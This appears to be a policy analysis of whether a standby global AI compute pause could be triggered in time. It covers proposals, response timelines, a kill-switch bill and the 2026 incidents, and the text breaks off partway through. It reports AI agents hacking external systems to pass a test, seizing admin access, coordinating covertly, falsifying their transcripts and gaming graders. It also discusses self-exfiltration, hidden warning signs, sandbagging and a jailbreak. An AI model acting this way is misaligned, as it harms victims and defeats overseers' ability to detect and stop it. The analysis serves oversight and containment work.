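# Could a Standby Global Compute Pause Be Triggered Before a Misaligned AI Becomes Uncontainable?

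## The proposal and the timing problem

A standby global compute pause is a proposed emergency mechanism that would shut down most of the world's industrial AI hardware for a year or two if AI systems began to escape human control. Governments and chip makers would build it in advance and use it only in an emergency. Compute means processing capacity, chiefly the specialised data-centre chips that companies use to build and run AI systems. The best-known version comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. In his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, he described a capability to cut the compute available worldwide by roughly 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical period, "to buy more time for humanity to prepare". By September 2026 the general press had taken up the subject. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reported in Scientific American that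 experts were considering what an emergency stop would entail and who would decide to use it.

The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces or improves a model, and inference runs a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. The result of training is a file of numbers called the weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Training a leading model takes an enormous cluster, but running one copy takes a small fraction of that. If a company loses control of a copy of its weights, closing the data centre where it trained the model will not stop that copy from running elsewhere.

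A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment alone still leaves people in charge, since they can retrain the system or unplug it. Loss of control means that human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous system. The phrase now appears in a Californian statute and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but policymakers have no shared, actionable definition of it, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Gruetzemacher's (2026) incident-response framework applies the phrase to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, which could describe a single rogue program on a rented server. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses it to mean that AI disempowers humanity, with extinction the likely result. The definition matters for designing a trigger because a pause tied to the rogue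 program might still do some good, while one tied to the disempowerment of humanity would come too late to prevent it.

### Why an advocate of decentralisation proposed it

Buterin distrusts central authority, so a switch over the world's chips looks like something he would oppose. He had spent the year before the essay promoting d/acc (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack without further centralising power. Examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure software, and tools that help the public judge contested claims.

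Buterin found the objection from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They conceded that the world could build all of those defences in half a century. But AI that matches humans might be three years away, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, another three. On that schedule, they argued, the defences would arrive too late, and someone would have to slow the dangerous technology as well. Talk of short deadlines has grown since. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, declared that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would shape the world that followed, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. An executive's forecast proves little about dates. Buterin, who did not claim to know the date either, asked what he would support if the risk were high and the deadline perhaps five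 years off.

Buterin was wary of ordinary regulation. SB-1047, a Californian bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but when he wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their own armed forces, which he thought were the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. So he turned first to liability. People harmed by an AI could sue its users, the firms that deploy it or its developers, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment that the AI hacks and uses to cause catastrophic harm. Liability adapts to new technology better than a fixed cost threshold does. But it doesn't cover militaries, as he admitted, and because it works by making people careful beforehand, it provides no way to respond once a system has escaped human control.

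Buterin said he would "go for" the compute cut if he were convinced that the world needed a stronger measure than liability. Holding the capability in reserve would place little burden on developers. Limiting the cut to 90 to 99 per cent of compute, and to industrial hardware, would spare governments from putting kill switches in laptops or coercing every small country. The chips would halt unless international bodies kept signing an authorisation, so no government could easily exempt its own army. A critic replied that the plan was naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, Coinlive reported, but thought it less difficult than other pauses because people would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began.

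Buterin proposed the cut for two purposes. The first, buying time to prepare, works only if the pause starts while people still have the upper hand. The second is to help people fight a superintelligence that is already at large, and he suggested that cutting compute tenfold to hundredfold could decide who wins a fast-moving battle. In that case, the 1 to 10 per cent of compute still running matters a great deal. The effect on the defenders matters too, because a cut with no exemptions would also take away most of their AI tools. He offered no evidence on how such a battle would go, and probably nobody has any.

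He acknowledged that the pause, like liability, could only be a stopgap. His rule of thumb was that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. If the supercomputer is, say, 100,000 times as powerful as the laptop, closing that gap in five years takes a tenfold gain every year from faster chips and more efficient software combined. At that pace, a 90 per cent cut in computing power sets AI back by one year of progress and a 99 per cent cut by two, after which the chips still running could do what the full stock did on the day of the halt. Progress during a pause would probably be slower, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms and most of the chips would be idle. Even so, this estimate is consistent with his modest goal of a year or two.

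### Insurance or a planned stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants much of the same technical, legal and institutional infrastructure built, and wants it used. Barnett and Scher, of its technical governance team, call this infrastructure an Off Switch. It would let a legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. For now they ask only that humanity "preserve the option to Halt", because they see too little political will for more. But they think a Halt is the most credible way to avoid extinction, and they want it to last, possibly for decades, until researchers have robust solutions to the technical problems of making powerful AI safe. The Halt might begin with emergency measures against an immediate danger, continue as a pause of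 months to years, and then become a long moratorium.

Buterin proposes the pause as insurance, held in reserve while AI development continues. Basu (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a stop to AI data centres, Buterin said the ability to cut compute by 90 to 99 per cent would be better. He has also suggested agreeing in advance on triggers for the pause, including a pandemic, a jump in unemployment and signs of lost control, according to Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, an Israeli news item. He has since moved some way towards slowing down immediately. On 8 November 2026 he backed a slower build-out of data centres, arguing that better algorithms would let today's data centres do within four years what bigger ones could do in two, according to Frances (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*.

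The two camps still agree on some points. Barnett and Scher expect people who reject their view of extinction risk to want an Off Switch anyway, for use against terrorism or the spread of dangerous capabilities. They would rather have a treaty that binds all parties equally than a national project that wins a race and then imposes a halt on everyone else. Buterin also wants any limit to apply to everyone equally. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that by December 2026 he was arguing against a plan in which one supposedly safe company gains a decisive lead and shuts down its rivals.

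They disagree about what a year or two could achieve. Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, and he would use it to work on defences. Barnett and Scher doubt that defences can keep up, because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, a pause of fixed length would end with the danger still present, so the pause would have to last until a set condition is met.

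A planned stop can begin on any day that governments choose, while a standby pause can begin only after somebody has noticed an emergency. MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda, which treats April 2026 as the present, notes that humanity might decide not to wait for a warning, since there is no guarantee that one will come before a calamity. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explain a newer planned stop that also doesn't depend on anyone spotting an emergency. For about ten years, manufacturers would make only chips that run existing models and cannot practically train new ones.

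### The timing test

A standby pause has to satisfy an inequality:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time from the first detectable sign until the system is uncontainable*

The timeline starts at the first trace that a competent observer with access to the right records could have spotted, whether or not anyone did. Time to notice runs from that trace until someone with the standing to raise an alarm understands what it is. Time to decide runs from the alarm to a valid order, and time to stop runs from the order until the chips have stopped running. A system is uncontainable if it would keep operating, and could recover, even if the pause went exactly as designed.

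In a hypothetical case, engineers take three days to interpret strange log entries, governments take four more to agree on a pause, and the chips keep running until their weekly authorisation lapses, up to seven days later. The pause therefore takes effect up to fourteen days after the entries appear. If the system needs only ten days to become uncontainable, the pause could come up to four days too late, even though every part of the plan worked.

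Building the mechanism in advance shortens the time needed to notice a threat, decide on a pause and stop the hardware. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, judges that complete improvisation is likely to take too long in an AI crisis and recommends that states prepare instruments in advance. MIRI estimates that the infrastructure for an off switch could take years to build, so a government that started only when the alarm sounded could need years to stop the hardware. Deciding takes preparation too. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes simulated crises in which participants who had no agreed triggers spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* identifies a similar gap in real institutions,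 which have no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response. To help with noticing, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that developers announce in advance which dangerous capabilities they will test for, how often, and which results will trigger which security measures.

Preparation of this kind does not lengthen the time between the first warning signs and the point where the AI can't be contained, and nobody could measure that time during a crisis. Officials would know when they had noticed the problem, but not how long the signs had been there or how much time was left. The sensible response is to act early, which means sometimes shutting down the world's AI unnecessarily. Barnett and Scher list the right balance between false alarms and missed ones among their open questions, and warn that if the switch is pressed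 too late, "humanity loses".

The system itself can also shrink the window by behaving well until it is ready to escape, which delays the first detectable sign but not the escape. RAND notes that models may behave differently in tests than in use, and MIRI notes that they may deliberately underperform on evaluations. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* says loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, which would give observers a long run of smaller signs. Both could be true of different systems, since clumsy early models may leave plenty of evidence while a more capable successor, the kind of system the pause is meant to stop, leaves very little.

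### Three grades of escape

A system can slip out of human reach by degrees, and what a halt can achieve depends on how far it has got.

A confined system's weights are stored and run only on hardware its developer controls. The system may be ignoring instructions, tampering with records or attacking outsiders over the network, but the developer can still cut the power, so containing it does not require a global pause. A pause could still be useful if rivals were about to build something similar.

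A copied system also runs on hardware its developer does not control, such as rented cloud servers or hacked machines, so the developer's own switch is no longer enough. Barnett and Scher's example of an emergency is a misaligned AI that exfiltrates itself, meaning that it moves its own weights out, and then tries to gain power. One of their research questions is how the world would shut such a system down, and the closest analogy they offer is the computer worm. Only a global halt stops copies on industrial chips without anyone having to know which building they are in.

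An entrenched system has money, accounts and human helpers. It can pay for new servers when it loses old ones, and its helpers can restart it or campaign against the halt. This is the grade that can be called uncontainable without qualification. It resembles the top of the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, where corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. According to RAND, containment may fail in this way if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

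If the first sign appears while the system is still confined, there may be time to pause before it escapes, and each day cut from the response improves the odds. If the first sign appears only after copies exist elsewhere, even an instant pause might not contain them. On Buterin's figures, 1 to 10 per cent of the world's compute would keep running. Purely for illustration, if the world had ten million H100-equivalents (AI chips counted by how many Nvidia H100s would match their performance), between 100,000 and a million would stay on, and a copy might be on some of them. Copies elsewhere would stop, but their weights would stay on disk. When the chips came back on in a year or two, any copy that investigators had not found and deleted could run again.

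So even an instant halt would only freeze most of a copied system for a while. Containment would then depend on how little compute the halt leaves running and on whether investigators can find every copy before it ends. A faster signature or a shorter meeting improves neither. If the first sign comes only after the system is entrenched, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero and no response is quick enough. An attempt to move the weights out of the developer's network is therefore close to the last warning after which speed alone could make the plan work.

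## Warning signs that could set off a pause

The timing test starts at the first detectable sign, so someone has to be watching and know beforehand which signs matter. The candidate signs are results on capability tests, behaviour during tests, incidents on other people's computers, and a measured speed-up in AI research. A sign that only one company can see is a weak basis for an order that stops everybody's chips, so it matters who sees each sign first and whether anyone else could check it.

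### Who sees each sign first

Capability tests give the earliest warning. A developer sets a skill level in advance, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, and tests each new model against it. The developer sees the score first, often for a model that outsiders cannot use. Outsiders can repeat the test only if the developer lets them run the model with its safety filters off.

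The score can also mislead. ExploitGym is a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents (models that work on their own with software tools) given unsolvable tasks looked for ways to cheat, and a pass obtained by cheating would overstate their skill. Even an honest pass shows only what a model could do and gives little evidence of what it is trying to do. Governments are unlikely to stop the world's data centres over a test score alone.

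Behaviour in tests is more directly related to the danger a pause is meant to prevent. An evaluator may catch a model resisting shutdown, concealing its actions or trying to copy itself. The evidence is in transcripts of the model's actions and written reasoning, or chain of thought. The developer holds these transcripts, and outsiders see only what it agrees to share.

The best outside check so far was limited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Two of them work for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report and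 asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A reader who commented on their LessWrong post wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes but acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. That is too slow to confirm an alarm, though a narrower check could establish the basic facts sooner.

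A real-world incident is the easiest warning sign for outsiders to verify, because it leaves traces on machines that the developer doesn't control. The victim may be the first to notice it but may not know that an AI system is responsible, let alone whose. By the time anyone notices, the system has already acted beyond its confines.

Faster AI research would be a different kind of warning sign because it would leave less time to act on every later one. If AI systems did a growing share of the work that improves AI, progress that now takes a year might take a few months. Only the developer has the records that would show this early, such as who wrote the code and how quickly experiments lead to improvements. Everybody else sees finished models, often months later. Acceleration also has no clear point at which it becomes an emergency, so somebody would have to set a threshold in advance, and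 the company with the most to lose from a pause would measure whether it had been crossed. Acceleration seems better suited to putting the people who watch for other signs on higher alert than to triggering a pause.

### How long the 2026 incidents took to notice

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that it never meant to release. It used an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. On 8 July agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get a passing score. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from each other, but Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

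Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring, which uses language models to pick real threats out of the daily noise, flagged the activity, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it could tell that an autonomous agent system had run the campaign but did not know which model powered it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

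On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged activity inside the company's own network that had no apparent link to Hugging Face. The two companies shared their findings on 20 July. Hugging Face recognised credentials that OpenAI's staff had just found, and its own investigation had identified the same outside account. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It had taken OpenAI nine days from the first breach to understand what its system had done.

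The delay is much longer when counted from the first detectable sign. Around 26 May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and other agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. They took the server offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet again. The first observed sign came about 46 days before the breach and about 55 days before the company connected it to the attack on Hugging Face.

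OpenAI's tools and staff noticed warning signs, but no one connected them. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board in early July. It admits that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", a line that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights.

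The company took ten days after the alert to shut down a single family of models on its own computers, even with everybody cooperating. Responders began halting the tests about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

OpenAI has since widened its automatic monitoring of chains of thought. The company says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but that claim is made with hindsight, and the outside investigators did not set out to check it. OpenAI also now expects teams paged about a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the default was to let the activity continue.

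A breach in Australia took far longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems did not detect the breach and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

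OpenAI learned of the breach in mid-August, when the attack on Hugging Face led it to review earlier training and test runs. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency concerned, on 10 September. Staff read the message the next day and told the national cyber-security agency on 15 September, but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, roughly 58 passed before OpenAI knew of the breach and 26 while it completed its account. OpenAI has said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

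Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Axios notes that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

| Incident | Breach began | Developer gave notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, to the victim | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the agency | 84 days |
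| Anthropic's three breaches | April | 30 July, to the public | at least 91 days |

In the hypothetical case that introduced the timing test, engineers needed three days to interpret the first strange log entries. The figures in the table suggest that three days was too short. They may still overstate the delay in a true emergency, since staff had no reason to hurry when nobody thought these systems threatened human control. But they may also understate it, because the table includes only incidents that somebody eventually found.

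### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress as H.R. 9917. It is still a bill, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it between the November elections and the new year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would give the federal government power over individual companies, which is far less than a global pause. But its drafters had to decide what would trigger that power, and anyone who designs a global pause will face the same choices.

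The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to outsiders through a hosted service or programming interface, and, with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revisit these definitions every year.

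Four kinds of event, which the bill calls covered incidents, could justify an emergency order:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by subverting monitoring or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

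Companies would have to keep the technical means to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary, acting through the government's cyber-security agency, could order action in proportion to the incident. In setting the rules, the Secretary would also consider graduated, milder measures: slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials would have no direct means of shutting the system down, as Anadolu explains. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. Fines could reach $20 million a day for ignoring an order and $2 million for other violations. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal the $500 million in annual revenue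 from the system that qualifies a company for these rules.

Under the bill, the Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Evidence of a credible risk would matter only to the milder measures that companies would have to be able to take. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds like a power to act on risk. The requirement makes little difference for a system that conceals its actions, because the concealment is itself a covered incident, but if a system had only crossed a capability threshold, the Secretary would have to wait for an incident.

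The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That might have shortened the 26 days OpenAI took to write to Australia, but the report would have gone to Homeland Security, not Canberra. The deadline would not have shortened the 58 days before OpenAI knew. The bill also does not specify when a company counts as aware. Some of OpenAI's staff saw agents going online in May, but its senior responders did not understand what was happening until July. The bill would exempt the reports from freedom-of-information laws, so outside researchers could not use them to check an alarm.

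The largest gap in the triggers is an exemption for testing. Every trigger applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's flaws in a controlled environment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a structured test, and Anadolu concludes that the incident would not necessarily have activated the law. The bill does not define "other structured testing". One could argue that the agents left the test when they left the controlled environment, but a company facing a $20 million daily fine would argue that they were still being tested.

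The commercial conditions may open a second gap. OpenAI says the model that drove most of the attack was a research prototype that it did not intend to release, so no outsider had access to it and it earned nothing. OpenAI itself would probably qualify because of the models it sells. Whether the law also covers its unreleased models depends on whether a court applies the conditions to each company or to each system. If they apply to each system, even a newly released model might fall outside the law in its first year, because it earned nothing the year before. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, was on sale in a more restricted form.

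The dates help to explain the mismatch. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, the day the attack ended and eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, although press coverage treated that disclosure as the catalyst for the bill. The drafters exempted testing before anyone outside OpenAI knew that a test had just produced such an attack.

The exemption makes sense because red-teamers try to provoke bad behaviour, and companies would have a reason to test less if every success counted as an incident. A narrower exemption could cover only what stays inside the test environment and end as soon as the system reaches someone else's computer. That would have caught the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July at the latest.

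### Why most alarms would be false

Broad triggers catch more real emergencies but also raise more false alarms, and when real emergencies are rare, most alarms can be false even if reviewers are accurate. Suppose that one suspicious sign in a thousand comes from a system that is slipping out of control, and that reviewers raise the alarm for 90 per cent of the real cases and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 signs, 100 are real, and reviewers catch 90 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless but produce 999 false alarms. Of the 1,089 alarms, only 90, or about 8 per cent, are real.

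The figures are guesses, since no real emergency exists to estimate them from, but they indicate which improvements would help most. Catching every real case instead of 90 per cent would raise the share of alarms that are real from 8 per cent to only 9 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent. Adding a second check of the same quality, based on independent evidence, would raise it to 89 per cent among alarms that passed both checks.

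Independent confirmation of a warning sign is hard to get when one company holds all the records. The link between the July attack and OpenAI was convincing because two companies found the same account and credentials in separate investigations. Two monitors reading the same transcript would share its errors, so the second would add much less evidence than a separate investigation.

False alarms also increase with the number of reviews. If five companies each assessed one sign a week, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year. No government could halt the world's AI hardware for a year or two that often. Limiting false alarms to one every twenty years would require a rate of about 0.02 per cent.

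### When a doubtful alarm justifies a pause

An alarm with an 8 per cent chance of being real can still justify a pause if the danger is great enough. A simple rule compares the expected benefit with the cost:

*pause if p × e × L > C*

Here *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *e* is the share of the loss that a pause could still prevent, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of the pause. Across the three grades of escape, *e* is high while a system is confined, lower once copies run elsewhere, and close to zero once the system is entrenched.

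If *p* is 8 per cent and a pause today would prevent 90 per cent of the loss (*e*), their product is 0.072, so the pause is worth ordering if the loss would be more than about 14 times the cost of the pause. If officials wait a week and *e* falls to 40 per cent, the loss has to be more than about 31 times the cost. After another week, with *e* down to 5 per cent, it has to be more than 250 times. The threshold rises because a later pause prevents less of the loss, even though the alarm is no less credible.

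Officials who wait usually hope to learn something, and that can be worth the delay. Say that a week's investigation would settle whether the alarm is real, and that they would then pause only if it was. Pausing at once gains the difference between the two values of *e* when the alarm is real, and wastes *C* when it is false. It is the better choice if

*p × (e today − e next week) × L > (1 − p) × C*

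With the same numbers, pausing at once is the best option if the loss would be more than 23 times the cost of the pause. Between 14 and 23 times, an immediate pause is better than doing nothing, but a week of investigation is better than either. Assuming a week would settle the matter is optimistic, since OpenAI needed 55 days from the first sign its staff saw, and a slower investigation strengthens the case for pausing at once.

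Most of the disagreement is about *L*. Someone who thinks human extinction is a real possibility will put *L* at thousands of times *C* and pause on almost any alarm, while someone who thinks the worst case is a wave of expensive hacking will almost never pause. Better monitoring won't settle that dispute, because it improves the estimate of *p* but not of *L*.

If *L* is very large, following the rule would also mean stopping the world's AI for every false alarm. After one or two mistaken pauses, governments would probably ignore the next alarm or dismantle the mechanism. *C* therefore includes the damage a false pause does to later pauses, as well as the lost output.

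Matching the response to the evidence offers a partial way out. Suspending one test harms its developer very little, so a small *p* is enough to justify it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule and the milder measures in the Kill Switch Act follow this logic. Officials could suspend one model on a single warning sign and reserve the global halt for evidence that several parties have confirmed. The milder steps also keep *e* high while people investigate, provided that the system is still confined. Once a copy is running elsewhere, officials have to decide on a global halt using the evidence they already have.

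### The "no fire alarm" argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign will ever bring general agreement that the time has come to act. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time. Five of eight groups of three did not report it, even when it made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who feigned calm reported it 10 per cent of the time.

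Yudkowsky argued that each student looked to the others to learn whether this was an emergency and saw people who seemed unconcerned. A fire alarm solves that problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. He claimed that there will be no equivalent for AI before it is too late. Experts are poor judges of how near a breakthrough is, even when it is their own. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. People also rarely say beforehand what sign would change their minds, so they can explain away each advance.

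If he is right, a standby pause would be hard to trigger, since it depends on governments agreeing that they have seen the sign. The events of 27 June at OpenAI look uncomfortably like the room with the smoke, because staff saw something odd, traced it to a test and let the test continue. One case proves little, though, and the staff may have misjudged the risk rather than feared embarrassment.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that something other than embarrassment may keep such groups in their seats, and that societies act on many risks without an alarm of this kind. Governments could also create an alarm by writing down in advance which events oblige them to meet and which oblige them to stop certain systems. Then no official would have to be the first to look worried. Yudkowsky's complaint that people won't commit themselves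 is a reason to make them do so early. But a list written in advance may leave out the case that arises, as the Kill Switch Act may have done.

His argument also mainly concerned how anyone would know that human-level AI was close. That applies to capability thresholds and the speed of research, where no single day stands out. An attack on a company's servers, by contrast, has a date and a victim, and the July attack led to responses including a bipartisan bill. Still, a bill that Congress had not passed four months later is much less than an order to stop chips. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get".

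### Systems that hide the signs

That remark suggests that the next system may be a capable one that hides its warning signs, which would be worse than general inaction. In the false-alarm calculation, if reviewers caught only 10 per cent of real cases instead of 90, an alarm would be real about 1 per cent of the time. The absence of an alarm would offer almost no reassurance, since it would lower the chance of a real emergency only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,100.

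The July transcripts contain the beginnings of such behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and that roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsification. OpenAI found similar attempts, but says that none it observed affected the logs ultimately passed to its automated graders and monitors. The two accounts may concern different records, but nobody has publicly reconciled them. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to rely on such logs in an emergency.

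Some of the details are reassuring. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found no case in which an agent reasoned about deceiving people. The agents also did not seem to disguise their chains of thought, where they wrote openly about cheating and even recognised that the attack was unethical. As long as models reason this openly, monitors that read the reasoning have a good chance of catching them. But these were models from mid-2026, and developers cannot assume that their successors will reason as openly.

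Evidence from weaker systems could trigger a pause without relying on the stronger model's honesty. If less capable models in a family show a tendency to escape or deceive, people can treat that as evidence about a more capable model trained in the same way, without waiting for that model to misbehave. This allows an earlier trigger but causes more false alarms, since the later model's training may have removed the fault.

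The other approach is to watch what the system can't operate without, including network traffic, payments for servers, and the records of the companies it touches. Hugging Face caught the July agents from its own security data, without seeing any of their reasoning. To stay hidden, a system would have to deceive both its developer's monitors and every outside organisation whose machines it used. That protection depends heavily on the organisation. In the Medicare case, the government missed an agent that had not even tried to hide.

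## Who would decide, and how long it would take

Once somebody understands a warning sign, several parties still have to act before any chips stop. The developer has to tell a national authority, the authority has to decide what to do and get other governments to agree, and whoever controls the switch has to carry out the order. Nobody has gone through this whole process, but governments and companies have gone through parts of it, and some of those episodes have recorded dates and even times of day.

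### From the developer to a government

The developer usually holds the evidence, so the chain normally starts when one company decides to call its government. Few rules govern that call. In their 2025 report on preparedness for loss of control, Elika Somani and colleagues at RAND treat escalation, or getting a warning to people with the power to act on it, as a separate task from detecting the danger or containing it. The missing thresholds mentioned earlier are most harmful at this step, because an engineer who suspects that a system is slipping out of control has no agreed point at which to call an official. There is also no agreed duty for the official who receives the call.

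OpenAI took 26 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow an American company 15 days. Those periods include time to write a careful report. A company would presumably act faster in an emergency, but it would still have to know who decides. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

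A warning can also bypass the developer, as happened in June 2026, when the US government forced a commercial AI product offline, apparently for the first time, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026).

### The order against Claude Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released two versions of its newest model. Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cyber-security work. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and the government had not objected, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended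 Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and failed. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained "national security threat". The models stayed up after the deadline passed.

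Anthropic received a written directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. A US official confirmed the sender in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used export controls, the rules that limit which technology may go to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the US used them this way. The directive covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the directive arrived and about a day after Amazon's call.

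Anthropic considered the evidence thin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account, in which Amazon's researchers got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

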